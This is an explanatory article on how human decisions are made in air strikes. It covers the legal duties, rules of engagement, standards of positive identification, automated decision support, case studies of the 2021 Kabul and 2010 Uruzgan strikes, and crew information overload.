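# Human judgement in air strikes: rules of engagement, collateral damage checks and automated decision support

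## Who decides in an air strike

An air strike is an attack with bombs or missiles that reach their target through the air. The weapon may come from a crewed fighter, a remotely piloted aircraft or, in the case of a cruise missile, a ship or submarine hundreds of kilometres away. By the time someone releases it, analysts have judged what the target is, staff have chosen the weapon, a lawyer has advised and a commander has approved the strike. Each of these people helps determine whom the strike will kill, so it is hard to say who decided, and the law does not assign the decision to a single person.

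### The three legal duties

The law of war places three duties on an attacker, and most checks in a strike exist to meet one of them. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions, contains the fullest written version of these duties.

An attacker may attack only military objectives. An object qualifies if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying, capturing or neutralising it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* (2020 or later) gives the example of a house, which normally fails this test but can pass once an enemy runs a command post from it. The United States treats military equipment and bases, and objects that contain military objectives, as lawful targets without asking what advantage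 their destruction would bring. Civilians are protected from attack unless, and for as long as, they take a direct part in the fighting.

The second duty is proportionality. Even against a military objective, an attack is unlawful if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. The test depends on what the attacker knew or should have known at the time of the decision. The number of dead found afterwards matters only as evidence of whether the forecast was reasonable. In Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy, writers who had served in military operations conceded that the comparison is highly subjective, because civilian harm and military advantage are different kinds of things and both are hard to measure. They thought the third duty protects civilians better in practice.

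That third duty is to take feasible precautions. Attackers must do what they feasibly can to verify the target, must choose weapons, tactics and targets that spare civilians where the military result allows it, must warn people when circumstances permit, and must cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful. A commander might send one drone ahead to look for civilians and a second to watch for passers-by while the first guides the weapon. "Feasible" is open to interpretation. In a declaration reproduced by WIPO (the UN's intellectual property agency), Algeria read it as feasible given the circumstances, information and means available at the time. On that reading, a drone needed more urgently elsewhere is not available, so how thoroughly an attacker must check for civilians depends partly on its other operations that day.

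By June 2025 the Protocol bound 175 states, including Britain, France, every member of the European Union and every member of NATO except the United States and Turkey. Israel, India and Turkey never signed it. The United States, Iran and Pakistan signed it in 1977 but never ratified it, so the Air Force publication is wrong to describe the United States as "not a signatory". States outside the treaty are subject only to customary law, which binds all states because they generally follow its rules and accept them as law. According to Just Security, the main targeting rules are customary law in both civil wars and wars between states. The Protocol itself covers only international conflicts.

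Whether a state has ratified the Protocol therefore matters less for the three duties than one might expect, but it can matter when an attacker is in doubt. The Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a house, school or place of worship is serving the enemy to presume that it is not. It is disputed whether customary law also requires attackers to resolve doubt in favour of civilian status.

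The Protocol's precautions apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack", in the plural, so more than one person in the same strike can owe the same duty. According to the 1987 commentary on the treaty, these people depend on information from others and cannot know every target themselves, but they should ask for more information when they have even slight doubt.

### A planned strike

A planned strike, which military writers call "deliberate", hits a target that staff chose and reviewed beforehand. A dynamic strike hits a target that somebody found, or that changed, while aircraft were already flying. The U.S. Air Force distinguishes the two by the time available and warns against equating planned strikes with fixed targets and dynamic strikes with moving ones.

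American doctrine, the most fully published, divides targeting into a cycle of six phases. Commanders set objectives; staff develop and rank targets; staff match weapons to them; the commander decides what to strike and assigns forces; units plan and fly the missions; and analysts assess the results, which inform the next cycle.

The process starts with an intelligence analyst, who has to show what the house is and what it does for the enemy. No single source can establish this. A photograph shows the roof and yard at one moment but not the rooms, and an intercepted call reveals what the speaker believed, which may be wrong. The analyst combines the sources, and other agencies then vet the result. According to the Joint Staff's briefing slides, *Joint Targeting Cycle and Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology (CDM)* (2009), the intelligence community votes on each target after examining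 its identity, location and function, and any civilian objects nearby.

The nomination of the house then goes to a targeting cell. The cell checks the no-strike list, which names places that are off limits, such as schools and hospitals. It picks an aim point, a weapon and a fuse, and produces a collateral damage estimate, a standard prediction of the harm to civilians and civilian objects near the target. A team in the air operations centre, the headquarters that runs the air campaign, merges nominations from all the services into one ranked draft list of targets.

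A military lawyer, called a judge advocate in the United States, reviews the target against the law and the rules of engagement, which are orders that set out when, against whom and with whose approval force may be used. The U.S. Air Force calls targeting "a command function", and the commander decides whether to give approval after receiving the lawyer's advice.

The joint force commander, who leads all the services in the operation, approves all or part of the ranked list of targets. A particular strike may need approval from someone more senior, usually because the expected number of civilian casualties exceeds the casualty cutoff value, the threshold above which a strike must go to a higher commander. Just Security gives the example of an estimate of two civilian deaths, which might move the decision from a dedicated targeting team to a one-star general. The United States has since dropped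 the term from its doctrine but still ties the level of approval to expected casualties. In the 2009 slides, the highest level of approval was for "sensitive" targets, which only the President or the Secretary of Defense could approve.

Staff then add the approved house to an air tasking order, which assigns missions to units for one day. An order usually takes 72 to 96 hours to prepare, and about five are at different stages at any time. The crew sent to strike the house may therefore be acting on a judgement whose main parts are three or four days old. To address this gap, doctrine calls for staff to keep validating the target until the strike, and for planners in the flying unit to check the coordinates, angle of impact, fuse settings and collateral damage considerations themselves.

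The pilot is the last person to decide whether to release a weapon. Permission to do so, called strike clearance, comes from whoever holds that authority. In a planned strike, the air component commander normally hands engagement authority to the crews once the joint force commander has approved the missions. The pilot then doesn't need to ask anyone again, provided the strike meets the rules of engagement and the day's special instructions. In the last few minutes, the pilot is also the person best placed to notice that a target house is full of children.

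### A dynamic strike

Suppose the enemy staff leave the house before the jets arrive, and a drone's camera shows what looks like the same group entering another building across town. The combat operations section of the air operations centre takes over and has only hours or minutes to do work that previously took days. The sequence has six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

A sensor operator or an analyst finds the group. To fix it, staff turn more sensors on the building and try to reach positive identification, which means reasonable certainty that the object of attack is a lawful military target. The 2009 slides assign that duty to many people, including commanders, observers, attack controllers, weapons operators and intelligence analysts. The sensor operator must then keep the group in view. If the camera loses the group, someone must identify it again before an attack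 may proceed.

The "target" step includes nearly all the work that the planned process spreads over several days. Staff review the no-strike list, the law and the rules of engagement, estimate collateral damage, match an aircraft and a weapon, and obtain approval. This can be the longest of the six steps, and the U.S. Air Force recommends running it in parallel with others to save time. Approval may come from the air component commander or from a delegate as junior as the chief of combat operations. According to doctrine, the authority should rest where the best information and a direct link to the crew are both available.

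The pilot's orders at take-off did not name this building, so at the engage step the pilot may need clearance from someone outside the operations centre. This can be a controller aboard a radar aircraft or a joint terminal attack controller, a specialist who directs aircraft from a forward position on the ground. When troops are under fire, there may be no time for a full collateral damage estimate, so the controller, jet pilot or drone operator makes a quick one in the field.

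In Afghanistan in 2009, a strike request could involve targets cells at three headquarters: the command in Afghanistan, the regional air operations centre and US Central Command. A commander then heard a briefing and approved or refused the request, and staff relayed the decision to everyone involved. According to the Joint Staff, the rules that applied depended on the nationality of the striking aircraft, with American rules governing only American aircraft. The choice of aircraft therefore affected which approvals were needed.

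Acting quickly has drawbacks, according to the doctrine. Crews may attack with a weapon loaded for a different mission and give less thought to fuses or the direction of approach. Staff absorbed in the daily routine can slip into what the Air Force calls "blind target servicing". Just Security states that civilians are at greatest risk when there is the least time to deliberate.

These procedures were also developed largely during counter-insurgency campaigns, against enemies who could not jam radio links or shoot down drones. Just Security expects many of them to be unworkable against an enemy of comparable strength. The U.S. Air Force foresees the same problem and wants junior leaders to act on their commander's intent when they lose contact with headquarters. In such a war, those junior leaders would have to make strike decisions with less of the information they need to make them well.

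### What the person at the trigger can see and stop

A fighter crew of one or two people has to fly the aircraft while judging the target. They see it through a camera pod, on a small screen, for as long as fuel and enemy defences allow. They can decline to drop a bomb at any point before release. After that, they can steer a laser-guided bomb away by moving the laser spot, within limits of time and distance, but they cannot redirect a standard satellite-guided bomb, which flies to the coordinates it was given. Satellite-guided bombs also work through cloud, so the crew may never see the target.

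The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft, typically a pilot and a sensor operator, sit in a ground station and may watch one building for hours. Analysts, lawyers and commanders can often watch the same pictures. The sensor operator aims the camera and, with a laser-guided missile, holds the laser on the target, so the operator may be the last person able to divert the missile. A camera zoomed in on one doorway misses a family coming round the corner, which is why the example above includes a second drone. Watching for a long time does not guarantee more review. The Air Force notes that when the aircraft that finds a target is also armed, the crew may complete the "target" and "engage" steps without a lengthy approval process.

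The person who launches a cruise missile normally cannot see the target, so the duty to verify it falls almost entirely on people who finish their work before launch. Planners elsewhere supply the coordinates and the route. The launch crew can check that the data are in order and halt the launch if told to, but they cannot check the intelligence by looking at the target themselves. Flight may last an hour or more, and a controller can redirect some modern missiles by data link, but the controller still needs someone to report that conditions at the target have changed.

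When reviewing a strike, it is therefore more useful to establish who last had a current view of the target, and whether that person could have stopped the attack, than to identify only who released the weapon.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

Software can enter this sequence as a decision-support system or as an autonomous weapon. A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets, while a person still makes the formal decision. An autonomous weapon, once a person has activated it, selects and attacks targets without further human action.

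A cruise missile may steer itself for an hour, but that does not make it autonomous in this sense, because people chose the point it flies towards. Decision support is older than the present wave of artificial intelligence. The 40-hour course in the 2009 slides set aside four hours for a software "wizard" that helped staff estimate collateral damage.

The AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile, uses radar to search for and identify enemy aircraft. The rules of engagement may require the pilot to confirm the radar's identification before attacking, so the pilot's share of the judgement can vary with the rules even when the missile is the same.

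In a dynamic strike, decision support can help at any step up to approval, by flagging a vehicle, proposing an aircraft or calculating an estimate. An autonomous weapon both chooses what to engage and engages it. This distinction is less clear in practice when a commander has only a few minutes to review a long queue of recommendations, because the formal decision may then amount to little more than assent. This concern underlies the demand for "meaningful human control". The exact meaning of the phrase is disputed, but the general idea is that people should have enough understanding, time and power to determine whom a force attacks.

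## Rules of engagement and identifying the target

Before a crew can ask for strike clearance, its rules of engagement must allow the attack and someone must have identified the target. People far above the crew set the rules, but the crew itself and analysts watching the same video often identify the target, and they may have only hours to do so.

### How the rules reach a crew

Rules of engagement combine law, national policy and the needs of a particular mission, according to Just Security's *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth’s War with the Rules of Engagement*. The law of war sets the minimum restrictions, and governments add their own. A government fighting a controversial counter-insurgency in a friendly country may forbid certain munitions in certain places, while one fighting an army as strong as its own may let troops fire on first contact. Commanders then add what the mission requires,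 such as a list of the armed groups that count as hostile.

Anyone reviewing a strike needs to know where a restriction came from, because a crew that breaks a rule stricter than the law has disobeyed an order but has not necessarily violated the law of war.

In the United States, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior officer, signs the standing rules of engagement. They cover self-defence, define a "hostile act" and "hostile intent", and explain how commanders can request extra permissions. Just Security reported in 2025 that the rules were last revised in 2005. Each regional command adapts them in a classified appendix to its operations order. Lawyers, planners and weapons specialists draft the appendix, and the commander approves it. Lower headquarters then adapt the rules again. Mark Martins, a retired general and military lawyer, counted as many as nine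 levels at which this can happen.

The rules of engagement may eventually be short enough to fit on a pocket card, like the one American ground troops carried into Iraq in 2003. Aircrews get their rules mainly from the special instructions issued with each day's tasking order and from preflight briefings. A card lists what is allowed and forbidden but not why, so crews also practise on scenarios in which the facts are unclear.

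In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), Michael Schmitt, a law professor, and Michael Schauss, a U.S. Army lawyer, describe someone digging a hole beside a road, possibly to plant a bomb. If commanders have declared an armed group hostile, the aircrew must establish that the digger belongs to it, and may then attack even if he poses no immediate threat. If the crew may fire only in self-defence, it must judge that he is committing a hostile act or is about to. If it has neither permission, the crew can only watch him and report.

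### Five questions before clearance

The Joint Staff's 2009 slides reduce the check before an attack to five questions. The order of the questions shows how each answer limits what a crew may do next. Current practice may differ, and much of it is classified.

1. Can I positively identify the object? If not, the crew may not attack. It can keep watching or ask for another sensor.
2. Are there civilians, protected buildings, involuntary human shields or serious environmental hazards within range of the weapon's effects? If there are none, the crew can ask for clearance with the weapon it has chosen.
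3. Could another weapon or method of attack spare them and still accomplish the mission? If so, the crew changes the plan, perhaps by delaying the fuse, moving the aim point or approaching from another direction.
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably injure or kill?
5. Would that harm be excessive for the military advantage, and must the decision go to a higher commander?

The fifth question combines a limit on authority with a legal limit. Someone more senior may still approve a strike if the estimate exceeds the casualty cutoff value, but nobody may approve it if the expected harm is excessive.

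The answers to the other four questions depend on the answer to the first. The collateral damage estimate counts civilians near the target, so it leaves out a civilian whom the crew has mistaken for the target. A crew can therefore answer those four questions carefully and still kill the wrong person.

The slides define positive identification using CJCSI 3160.01, an instruction issued by the chairman of the Joint Chiefs. The definition requires reasonable certainty that the target is lawful and that the rules of engagement allow the attack. The target must also be "functionally and geospatially defined", so staff must know what it does and exactly where it begins and ends. For example, if staff have reliable intelligence that an armed group uses a particular house, they still have not identified the house next door or a car that stops outside.

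The 2009 procedure was fairly cautious about buildings. It listed facilities of unknown function as protected, alongside homes, markets and banks. When a building served both soldiers and civilians, the commander had to decide whether its use was mainly military or civilian, and staff had to count any civilians working inside as potential casualties.

### How certain is "reasonably certain"?

Neither the definition nor the law gives a percentage. Additional Protocol I requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian "in case of doubt", but the diplomats who negotiated it between 1974 and 1977 never settled how much doubt that meant. The conference adopted neither of two proposed standards. Australia proposed presuming that a person was a civilian until someone had established otherwise. Belgium and Britain proposed ending the presumption once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that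 the person was about to commit a hostile act.

States agree that attackers may not act on speculation and may sometimes act despite some doubt, but they agree on little in between. Britain's military manual presumes that a person is civilian only where the doubt is "substantial", and adds that this doesn't override a commander's duty to protect the troops. France made a similar reservation when it ratified the Protocol. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine presumed that objects were civilian in cases of doubt, but contained no such presumption for people. The 2016 edition of the Pentagon's law of war manual denied that either presumption was customary law, but still forbade attacks based on "merely hypothetical or speculative considerations".

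Schmitt and Schauss think the search for a fixed threshold is a mistake. In their view, the more valuable the target, the more uncertainty an attacker may accept. They express this as a comparison:

V(effect) × P(effect) > V(harm) × P(harm)

The decision to attack weighs the expected benefit against the expected harm from misidentifying the target. The expected benefit is the value of what the attack should achieve, multiplied by the probability of achieving it. That probability depends on the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon kills or damages the target, and how likely that result is to produce the effect the attacker wants. Killing a commander may achieve very little if the enemy can replace them by the next morning. The expected harm is the weight of the harm if the target turns out to be a civilian, multiplied by the chance that the identification is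 wrong and the weapon hits.

Suppose the weapon is equally likely to kill whoever is in the building, and that killing the real commander would certainly have the desired effect. Under this comparison, if the military value of killing the commander equals the weight given to a mistaken killing, the attacker must be more than 50 percent sure of the identification. If the value is four times as great, anything above 20 percent is enough, so the attacker could strike someone who is probably a civilian.

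Schmitt and Schauss say that nobody should apply the formula mechanically, and they decline to say where the threshold lies. But they accept that a very valuable target may justify an attack despite "a significant likelihood of misidentification".

Two other legal scholars would be stricter, at least in such a case. Adil Haque requires the evidence that someone is a lawful target to clearly outweigh the evidence that they are a civilian, and to be reliable enough to justify a belief at all. Beyond that minimum, he requires more certainty when holding fire is less dangerous, because he considers mistakenly killing an innocent person morally worse than mistakenly sparing a dangerous one. Geoffrey Corn borrows from American search-and-seizure law. He would accept reasonable suspicion for ordinary military targets, probable cause for objects that are normally civilian, and a preponderance of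 evidence for civilians who have joined the fighting. For unconventional targets away from active hostilities, he suggests something close to clear and convincing proof.

Schmitt and Schauss reply that Haque brings in moral philosophy from outside the law, and that their own balance follows the logic of proportionality, where a larger military advantage can justify more civilian harm. That analogy is open to challenge because proportionality concerns bystanders near a lawful target, whereas the question here is whether the target is lawful. Their approach also depends heavily on the attacker's estimate of the target's value, which people who fear an imminent attack are likely to set high.

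Drawing on their experience teaching American and allied forces, they argue that the word "positive" in "positive identification" suggests a fixed legal threshold that doesn't exist. Commanders also use the term in rules of engagement to demand more than the law does, and governments can demand still more. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" about the target and about the absence of civilian casualties for counter-terrorism strikes outside active war zones. A reviewer therefore has to find out which standard applied to a strike before asking whether the crew met it.

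### Different rules within one coalition

Allied crews looking at the same target may have different orders because the rules of engagement can depend on the aircraft's nationality, as they did in Afghanistan in 2009. This gets more complicated when a crew from one country flies another country's aircraft.

In 2006 a British pilot flying an American Predator drone over Afghanistan "wavered" over a strike, apparently because of British rules of engagement. Matt Martin, an American mission commander, sent an American crew to the ground control station to take over. The new crew fired, and Martin reported four "hostiles" dead. Chris Cole of Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones, took the case from Martin's memoir and raised it with a retired deputy commander of the Royal Air Force in *Interview of Air Marshall Greg Bagwell*.

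Bagwell saw nothing improper in this. He said that when a British crew uses an American aircraft, each country has a "vote", because the United States decides what its aircraft may do and British rules still bind the crew. Planners usually avoid the problem by assigning an aircraft whose national rules permit the mission. If a target appears unexpectedly, they can move one aircraft away and bring in another. With a drone, they can change the crew instead.

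Cole worried that this would make it easy to get round the stricter country's rules and hard to hold anyone accountable. Bagwell answered that lawyers were directly involved in settling such conflicts. The 2006 case supports each of them in part. The British pilot's refusal may have reflected a national restriction that never applied to the Americans, in which case the second crew broke no rule by firing. But a pilot may also hesitate because the identification is weak, and changing the crew does not fix that. An investigator would need to know why the first pilot held back and whether anyone told the second crew, but neither is clear from Cole's account.

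### The Kabul strike of 29 August 2021

During the American withdrawal from Afghanistan, a suicide bomber killed 13 U.S. service members and more than 100 civilians at Kabul airport on 26 August 2021. Three days later, an American drone strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children, because a team of officers and analysts had mistaken an aid worker's car for one carrying a bomb.

U.S. Central Command (2021) published a timed account by its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie. In the 36 hours before the strike, the team, known as a strike cell, received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks by ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. Some reports conflicted with each other or with the drone footage. One recurring detail was that the attackers would use a white Toyota Corolla. The military also had intelligence that ISIS-K planners were using a compound, and it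 sent as many as six Reaper drones to watch it. A white Corolla arrived at the compound at 8:52 that morning.

The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, who worked for the aid organisation Nutrition and Education International. The drones followed him for about eight hours. The table compares the strike cell's reading of events with later explanations from McKenzie's briefing, the Air Force inspector general and declassified documents that the monitoring group Airwars (2023) examined.

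| Time | What the strike cell saw | How it read this | Later explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8:52 | Two men received a bag at the suspect compound | A link to the plot, since the airport attack had also involved a computer bag | A stop on the driver's errands |
| 11:19 | Men unloaded bags and jugs; at about that time, a report came in that an ISIS-K leader was dropping off supplies | The report was about this car | The car was at a compound that housed the aid organisation's office |
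| 14:00–15:47 | Men loaded the boot, "gingerly" according to one official | They were handling explosives | They were loading water |
| 16:51 | The car backed into a courtyard 3 km from the airport, and a man approached it | An attack was close, and the man was an accomplice | Ahmadi had come home |
| 16:53 | A Hellfire missile caused an unusually large fireball | The car had contained explosives | A propane tank had probably ignited |

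McKenzie called it "not a rushed strike", but later in the same briefing he said his forces had lacked the time to establish a pattern of life, meaning a record of someone's normal routine. The strike cell therefore could not compare what Ahmadi did on 29 August with what he did on an ordinary day. In *'People's Lives Are in Your Hands'* (Jones, 2021), a drone operator explained that crews watch some targets for weeks or months and that eight hours is short by comparison.

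Most of the observations the cell accumulated were weak evidence. An observation strengthens an identification only if it is more likely when the suspicion is true than when it is false. A bomber might load heavy containers into a car, but so might a man who delivers water. The cell seems to have counted such events as support for a conclusion it had already reached.

The Air Force inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, called this confirmation bias. He interviewed 29 people, 22 of whom had been directly involved. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that he found the cell's interest in the car reasonable. He thought the failure lay in inferring that the intelligence referred to that particular house and car, and probably not in the intelligence itself. McKenzie also maintained that the compound where the surveillance began did belong to ISIS-K, and that rockets came from it the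 next day. By the 2009 definition, the military had grounds for suspecting a place but never properly defined its target.

Communication was also poor. Support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure text chat. The strike cell, in Qatar, believed the courtyard held two adult men and no civilians, although trees and an overhang blocked part of the view. Said's investigators later found evidence in the video of a child at the compound two minutes before launch. Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* quoted Said, who acknowledged to reporters that he had weeks to go over the data, whereas the cell had hours.

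Said recommended a procedure to counter confirmation bias, better sharing of information within the cell and with its supporting teams, and a better check for civilians. He found no violation of the law of war. His finding fits a legal test based on what attackers reasonably believed when they fired, but outsiders cannot fully assess it. According to Axios' *Pentagon review finds no violation of law in drone strike* (2021), Said kept the full report classified to protect sources and methods. The Intercept (2021) objected that he shared no specific intelligence, and described the evidence that can lead to a fatal strike as "often razor thin".

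The type of strike also mattered. The cell acted under self-defence rules, and McKenzie said that later strikes in Afghanistan would probably have to meet a higher standard than reasonable certainty. Said's recommendations likewise covered only urgent defensive strikes in cities. Misidentification may not be limited to such strikes. Airwars describes a strike in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016 in which coalition forces watched a building for six hours, wrongly concluded that the people there had weapons and tactical vests, and killed at least seven civilians. In Ramadi, Iraq, in 2015, observers mistook a child for "an unknown heavy object" and noticed the error only when they replayed the video on a 62-inch television.

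### American rules since 2025

In February 2025, U.S. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a directive that gave commanders more freedom to order air strikes and raids outside conventional battlefields. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* cited officials who said the directive also widened the range of people commanders could target. Under President Biden, such strikes had typically focused on senior leaders of terrorist groups. Hegseth confirmed the CBS report in a post that read "Correct." Commanders no longer needed case-by-case approval from Washington, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Trump Admin Loosens Rules for US Military Airstrikes*.

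The Pentagon offered no further official explanation. An official quoted in Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) said the change was made partly because military leaders had complained that White House involvement slowed strikes on targets that might soon disappear. Air Force Times reported that senior officers could now act without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation. Hegseth signed the directive at a meeting with leaders of U.S. Africa Command, and CBS News could not establish whether it covered other commands.

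A leaked 2013 study, which CBS News used for comparison, describes a demanding approval process for strikes in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012. Seven decision-makers, including the president, had to agree unanimously. Two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved terrorist organisation, and no intelligence could contradict this. Officials said the Biden administration had used similar policies, but it is unclear how many of these conditions survived in 2025.

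The documented change concerns who may approve a strike and whom commanders may target. No published text shows that the Pentagon altered the definition of positive identification, and a directive cannot lower the legal minimum. But moving approval to lower levels of command can affect how reliably staff identify targets, because fewer people outside the operation have a chance to object. A senior defence official told CBS News that the new process could weaken terrorist groups faster, but that it also raised the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties.

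Hegseth's public statements went much further. At Quantico, Virginia, in September 2025, he told hundreds of generals and admirals that there would be "no more politically correct and overbearing rules of engagement", only common sense and "maximum lethality and authority for warfighters". In March 2026, days after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, he said that American forces were operating with "maximum authorities" and "no stupid rules of engagement". The New Republic's *Hegseth Makes Shocking Admission on How Iran Strikes Are Operating* took this as an admission that he did not care about such rules. But commanders grant authorities through rules of engagement, so "maximum authorities" would more naturally describe very permissive rules than none at all.

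A serious argument for looser rules is that a target may escape while a request passes through several headquarters, and that officers close to the fighting may understand it better than officials in Washington. Hegseth also blames Iran for placing military assets beside schools and hospitals. His critics at Just Security reply that he sees the rules as a junior officer would, as limits on the individual soldier, and overlooks how they help tie force to strategy and preserve public support. They also fear that leaders' contempt for the rules encourages soldiers to break them.

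Evidence on the effects of looser rules is suggestive at best. Jones cites figures from Brown University's Costs of War Project that put the rise in civilians killed by air strikes in Afghanistan at 330 percent by 2020, after the United States relaxed its rules in 2017. But the United States and its allies also carried out more strikes in those years, partly to put pressure on the Taliban in negotiations, so the figures do not show how much more dangerous each strike became. According to ProPublica (2026), the Pentagon confirmed that the air campaign in Yemen in spring 2025 killed 153 civilians, but it is unclear whether the February directive applied there.

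Senior officers have resisted parts of Hegseth's programme. When he asked commanders about cutting the staff who work to protect civilians, Central Command warned that losing them would increase the "risk of target misidentification". He cut most of the posts anyway. During the war with Iran, the command's new head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told his troops in a memo quoted by Recently Heard that their commitment to the law of armed conflict was "not a constraint on our lethality". The orders showing which restrictions Cooper's crews had to follow remain classified.

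## How much a crew can take in and record

Before it attacks, a crew must establish the facts that the rules of engagement require while also flying the aircraft, answering the radio and recording events. These tasks compete for the crew's attention. When a strike goes wrong, the crew may have received a decisive piece of information but had no time to read it, or someone may have read it and dismissed it. These failures need different remedies, and the record of a 2010 American strike in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, is detailed enough to help tell them apart.

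### What reaches the crew

The pilot of a single-seat fighter has video from the camera pod, displays of aircraft that the fighter's radar has detected, and tracks that other units send by data link, a radio network for sharing positions and targets. The pilot may hear radio calls from a controller on the ground, a wingman, a tanker crew and the headquarters that assigns new tasks, sometimes two at once. A warning sounds if a hostile radar locks on to the aircraft. The pilot also has to watch the fuel and the weather, which determine how long the aircraft can stay.

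Mike Sutton commanded a Royal Air Force squadron of Typhoon fighters over Iraq and Syria. In *The Longest Night*, an interview on the website of the manufacturer, Eurofighter, he described flying sorties of six to eight hours every other day for weeks. Some sorties consisted of hours of circling and waiting, while others involved one urgent task after another and repeated weapon releases to help troops in danger. He found decisions hardest when priorities competed, and flying was busiest when he had to balance time over the target against fuel, refuelling, weather and several requests for help.

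Sutton considers the Typhoon straightforward to fly. He said new pilots struggle most when they become "task saturated and mentally overloaded". Pilots have to learn to concentrate on what matters most, which he thinks only experience can teach. This is one officer's recollection, but a company that sells the aircraft has little reason to exaggerate how easily Typhoon pilots become overloaded.

He also described having to ignore a warning that a Russian missile radar had locked on to his jet above a large city. Pilots train to respond to a lock almost by instinct, but the standard response would have been inappropriate there, and intelligence suggested that a launch was unlikely. The lock lasted five minutes, and a pilot in that position has little attention left for a target.

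The crew of a remotely piloted aircraft is under less physical strain and can divide the work. The Predator crew that watched the convoy in Uruzgan sat in Nevada. It included a sensor operator, a pilot who also spoke to the troops, and a mission intelligence coordinator who handled text chat. Image analysts in Florida, known as screeners, watched the same video and typed what they saw.

The extra people send more messages, and not all of them can speak to each other directly. The analysts in Florida had no direct link to the troops. When they spotted something, they typed it into the chat, the coordinator read it aloud, the pilot decided whether to pass it on by radio, and a controller on the ground told his commander. Anyone along the way could reword the report, delay it or drop it. The people involved can also be far apart. The Los Angeles Times' *Multiple missteps led to drone killing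 U.S. troops in Afghanistan* describes a 2011 strike involving Marines in Afghanistan, a drone crew in Nevada, an analyst in Indiana and an intelligence coordinator in California.

### What the crew has to record

Equipment makes some records of a strike automatically, while someone who is already busy has to make the others. Practice differs between air forces and aircraft, but these are the main types.

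| Record | Who or what makes it | Attention it takes during the attack | What reviewers use it for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cockpit or drone video | The aircraft or ground station records it | Little, unless the crew has to adjust the picture | To establish what was visible, and when |
| Voice recordings | Equipment records the radio and often the intercom | None | To find out who knew what and who gave strike clearance |
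| Chat logs | Software saves what people type | Someone has to type and read each message | To compare an analyst's wording with what the crew passed on |
| Headquarters log | Troops report by radio or telephone and staff write it down | Considerable, for both sender and recipient | To establish what senior officers knew |
| Strike report | The crew or controller reports the weapon, time, place and visible result | Most of the work comes just after impact | To compare the planned attack with what happened |
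| First damage assessment | The crew and analysts search the scene by camera | It competes with watching for survivors or new threats | To make an early estimate of deaths and check whether the target was real |

Even an automatic record can take some of a crew's attention. According to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, an essay based on the military investigation, the sensor operator during the Uruzgan strike zoomed out, cleared the data from the screen and said he would hold the picture for about ten seconds to provide a still image. The camera could not follow anyone more closely during those seconds.

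Automatic records also cover some people better than others. Alexander Holder studied the strike for Article 36, a British group that campaigns for tighter controls on weapons. In *The Compliance Trap and the Protection of Civilians*, Holder (2021) explains that the official transcript includes everything the Predator crew said among themselves, but other people's words only when they spoke to the crew by radio. Reviewers can therefore read the crew's crude remarks but not what the ground commander said to the controller beside him. Reviewers should allow for this difference, because it is easier to find fault with people whose every word is recorded.

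### When information outruns attention

Data saturation is the state in which information arrives faster than the crew can read, weigh and act on it. Suppose a pilot receives 20 items every minute and each needs four seconds of attention. The pilot has time for only 15, and must ignore the other five or let them accumulate. If they accumulate, 50 items are waiting after ten minutes, and clearing them would take 200 seconds even if nothing new arrived. If the pilot also spends 12 seconds of each minute on records, there is time for only 12 items.

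A second crew member saves less than half the time, because the two have to tell each other what they have found. If they split 20 items evenly, each needs 40 seconds for ten items. If they discuss half of the 20 items for two seconds each, both spend another 20 seconds talking or listening, which fills the 60 seconds available.

Real messages vary in length and importance, and they tend to come in bursts. A crew may have a quiet morning and still get more messages than it can take in during the two minutes before weapon release. The outcome also depends on which five items the pilot ignores, because missing a message about a child may cause harm that missing a routine fuel reading usually would not.

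People in this state usually keep working. They drop some tasks, which is sensible if they choose the right ones. They may focus on a single source, and may stop checking sources against each other because skipping a check saves time and has no immediate consequence.

Fixation can cause a crew to lose its own aircraft. A Predator crashed in Afghanistan on 3 October 2009, shortly after one crew handed it over to another. According to the U.S. Air Force, the first crew had received orders during the flight to support American and Afghan troops under attack. In Air Combat Command's *Officials release MQ-1B Predator accident report*, the head of the accident board blamed "channelized attention" by both pilots, meaning that they focused so tightly that they lost track of the wider situation.

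Experiments suggest that video is especially likely to absorb attention. Oron-Gilad and Parmet tested the effect of adding video from an unmanned ground vehicle to the display people used on a patrol. Participants with the video took longer to get their bearings and to respond to threats. They also reported a heavier workload, more frustration and more difficulty dividing their attention.

In a simulation of decisions under pressure, McGuirl, Sarter and Woods gave participants aerial imagery along with spoken and written messages. Participants paid more attention to the imagery, trusted it more and did little to check it against the other sources. Nearly all missed important changes that appeared in the messages but not in the imagery. Marusich and colleagues found that extra information, even when accurate and relevant, can reduce people's grasp of a situation and their trust in teammates.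 None of these experiments involved a real strike, so they make it plausible that the same problems affect strikes but do not show how often.

### The Uruzgan strike of 21 February 2010

At 3 a.m., an American special forces team landed with Afghan soldiers and police near Khod, a village in Uruzgan province, to look for a suspected Taliban explosives factory. Intercepted radio calls suggested that insurgents were gathering to attack them. A few miles to the north, the crew of an AC-130 gunship found vehicles heading towards the village.

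*Transcripts of U.S. drone attack* (Cloud, Moore and Welsh, 2011) contains the official transcript of what followed. American personnel watched the convoy for more than four hours before two helicopters destroyed all three vehicles at 08:46. The passengers were Hazara civilians, members of an ethnic group the Taliban had persecuted, and were travelling together for safety. American investigators counted 15 or 16 dead, while village elders named 23.

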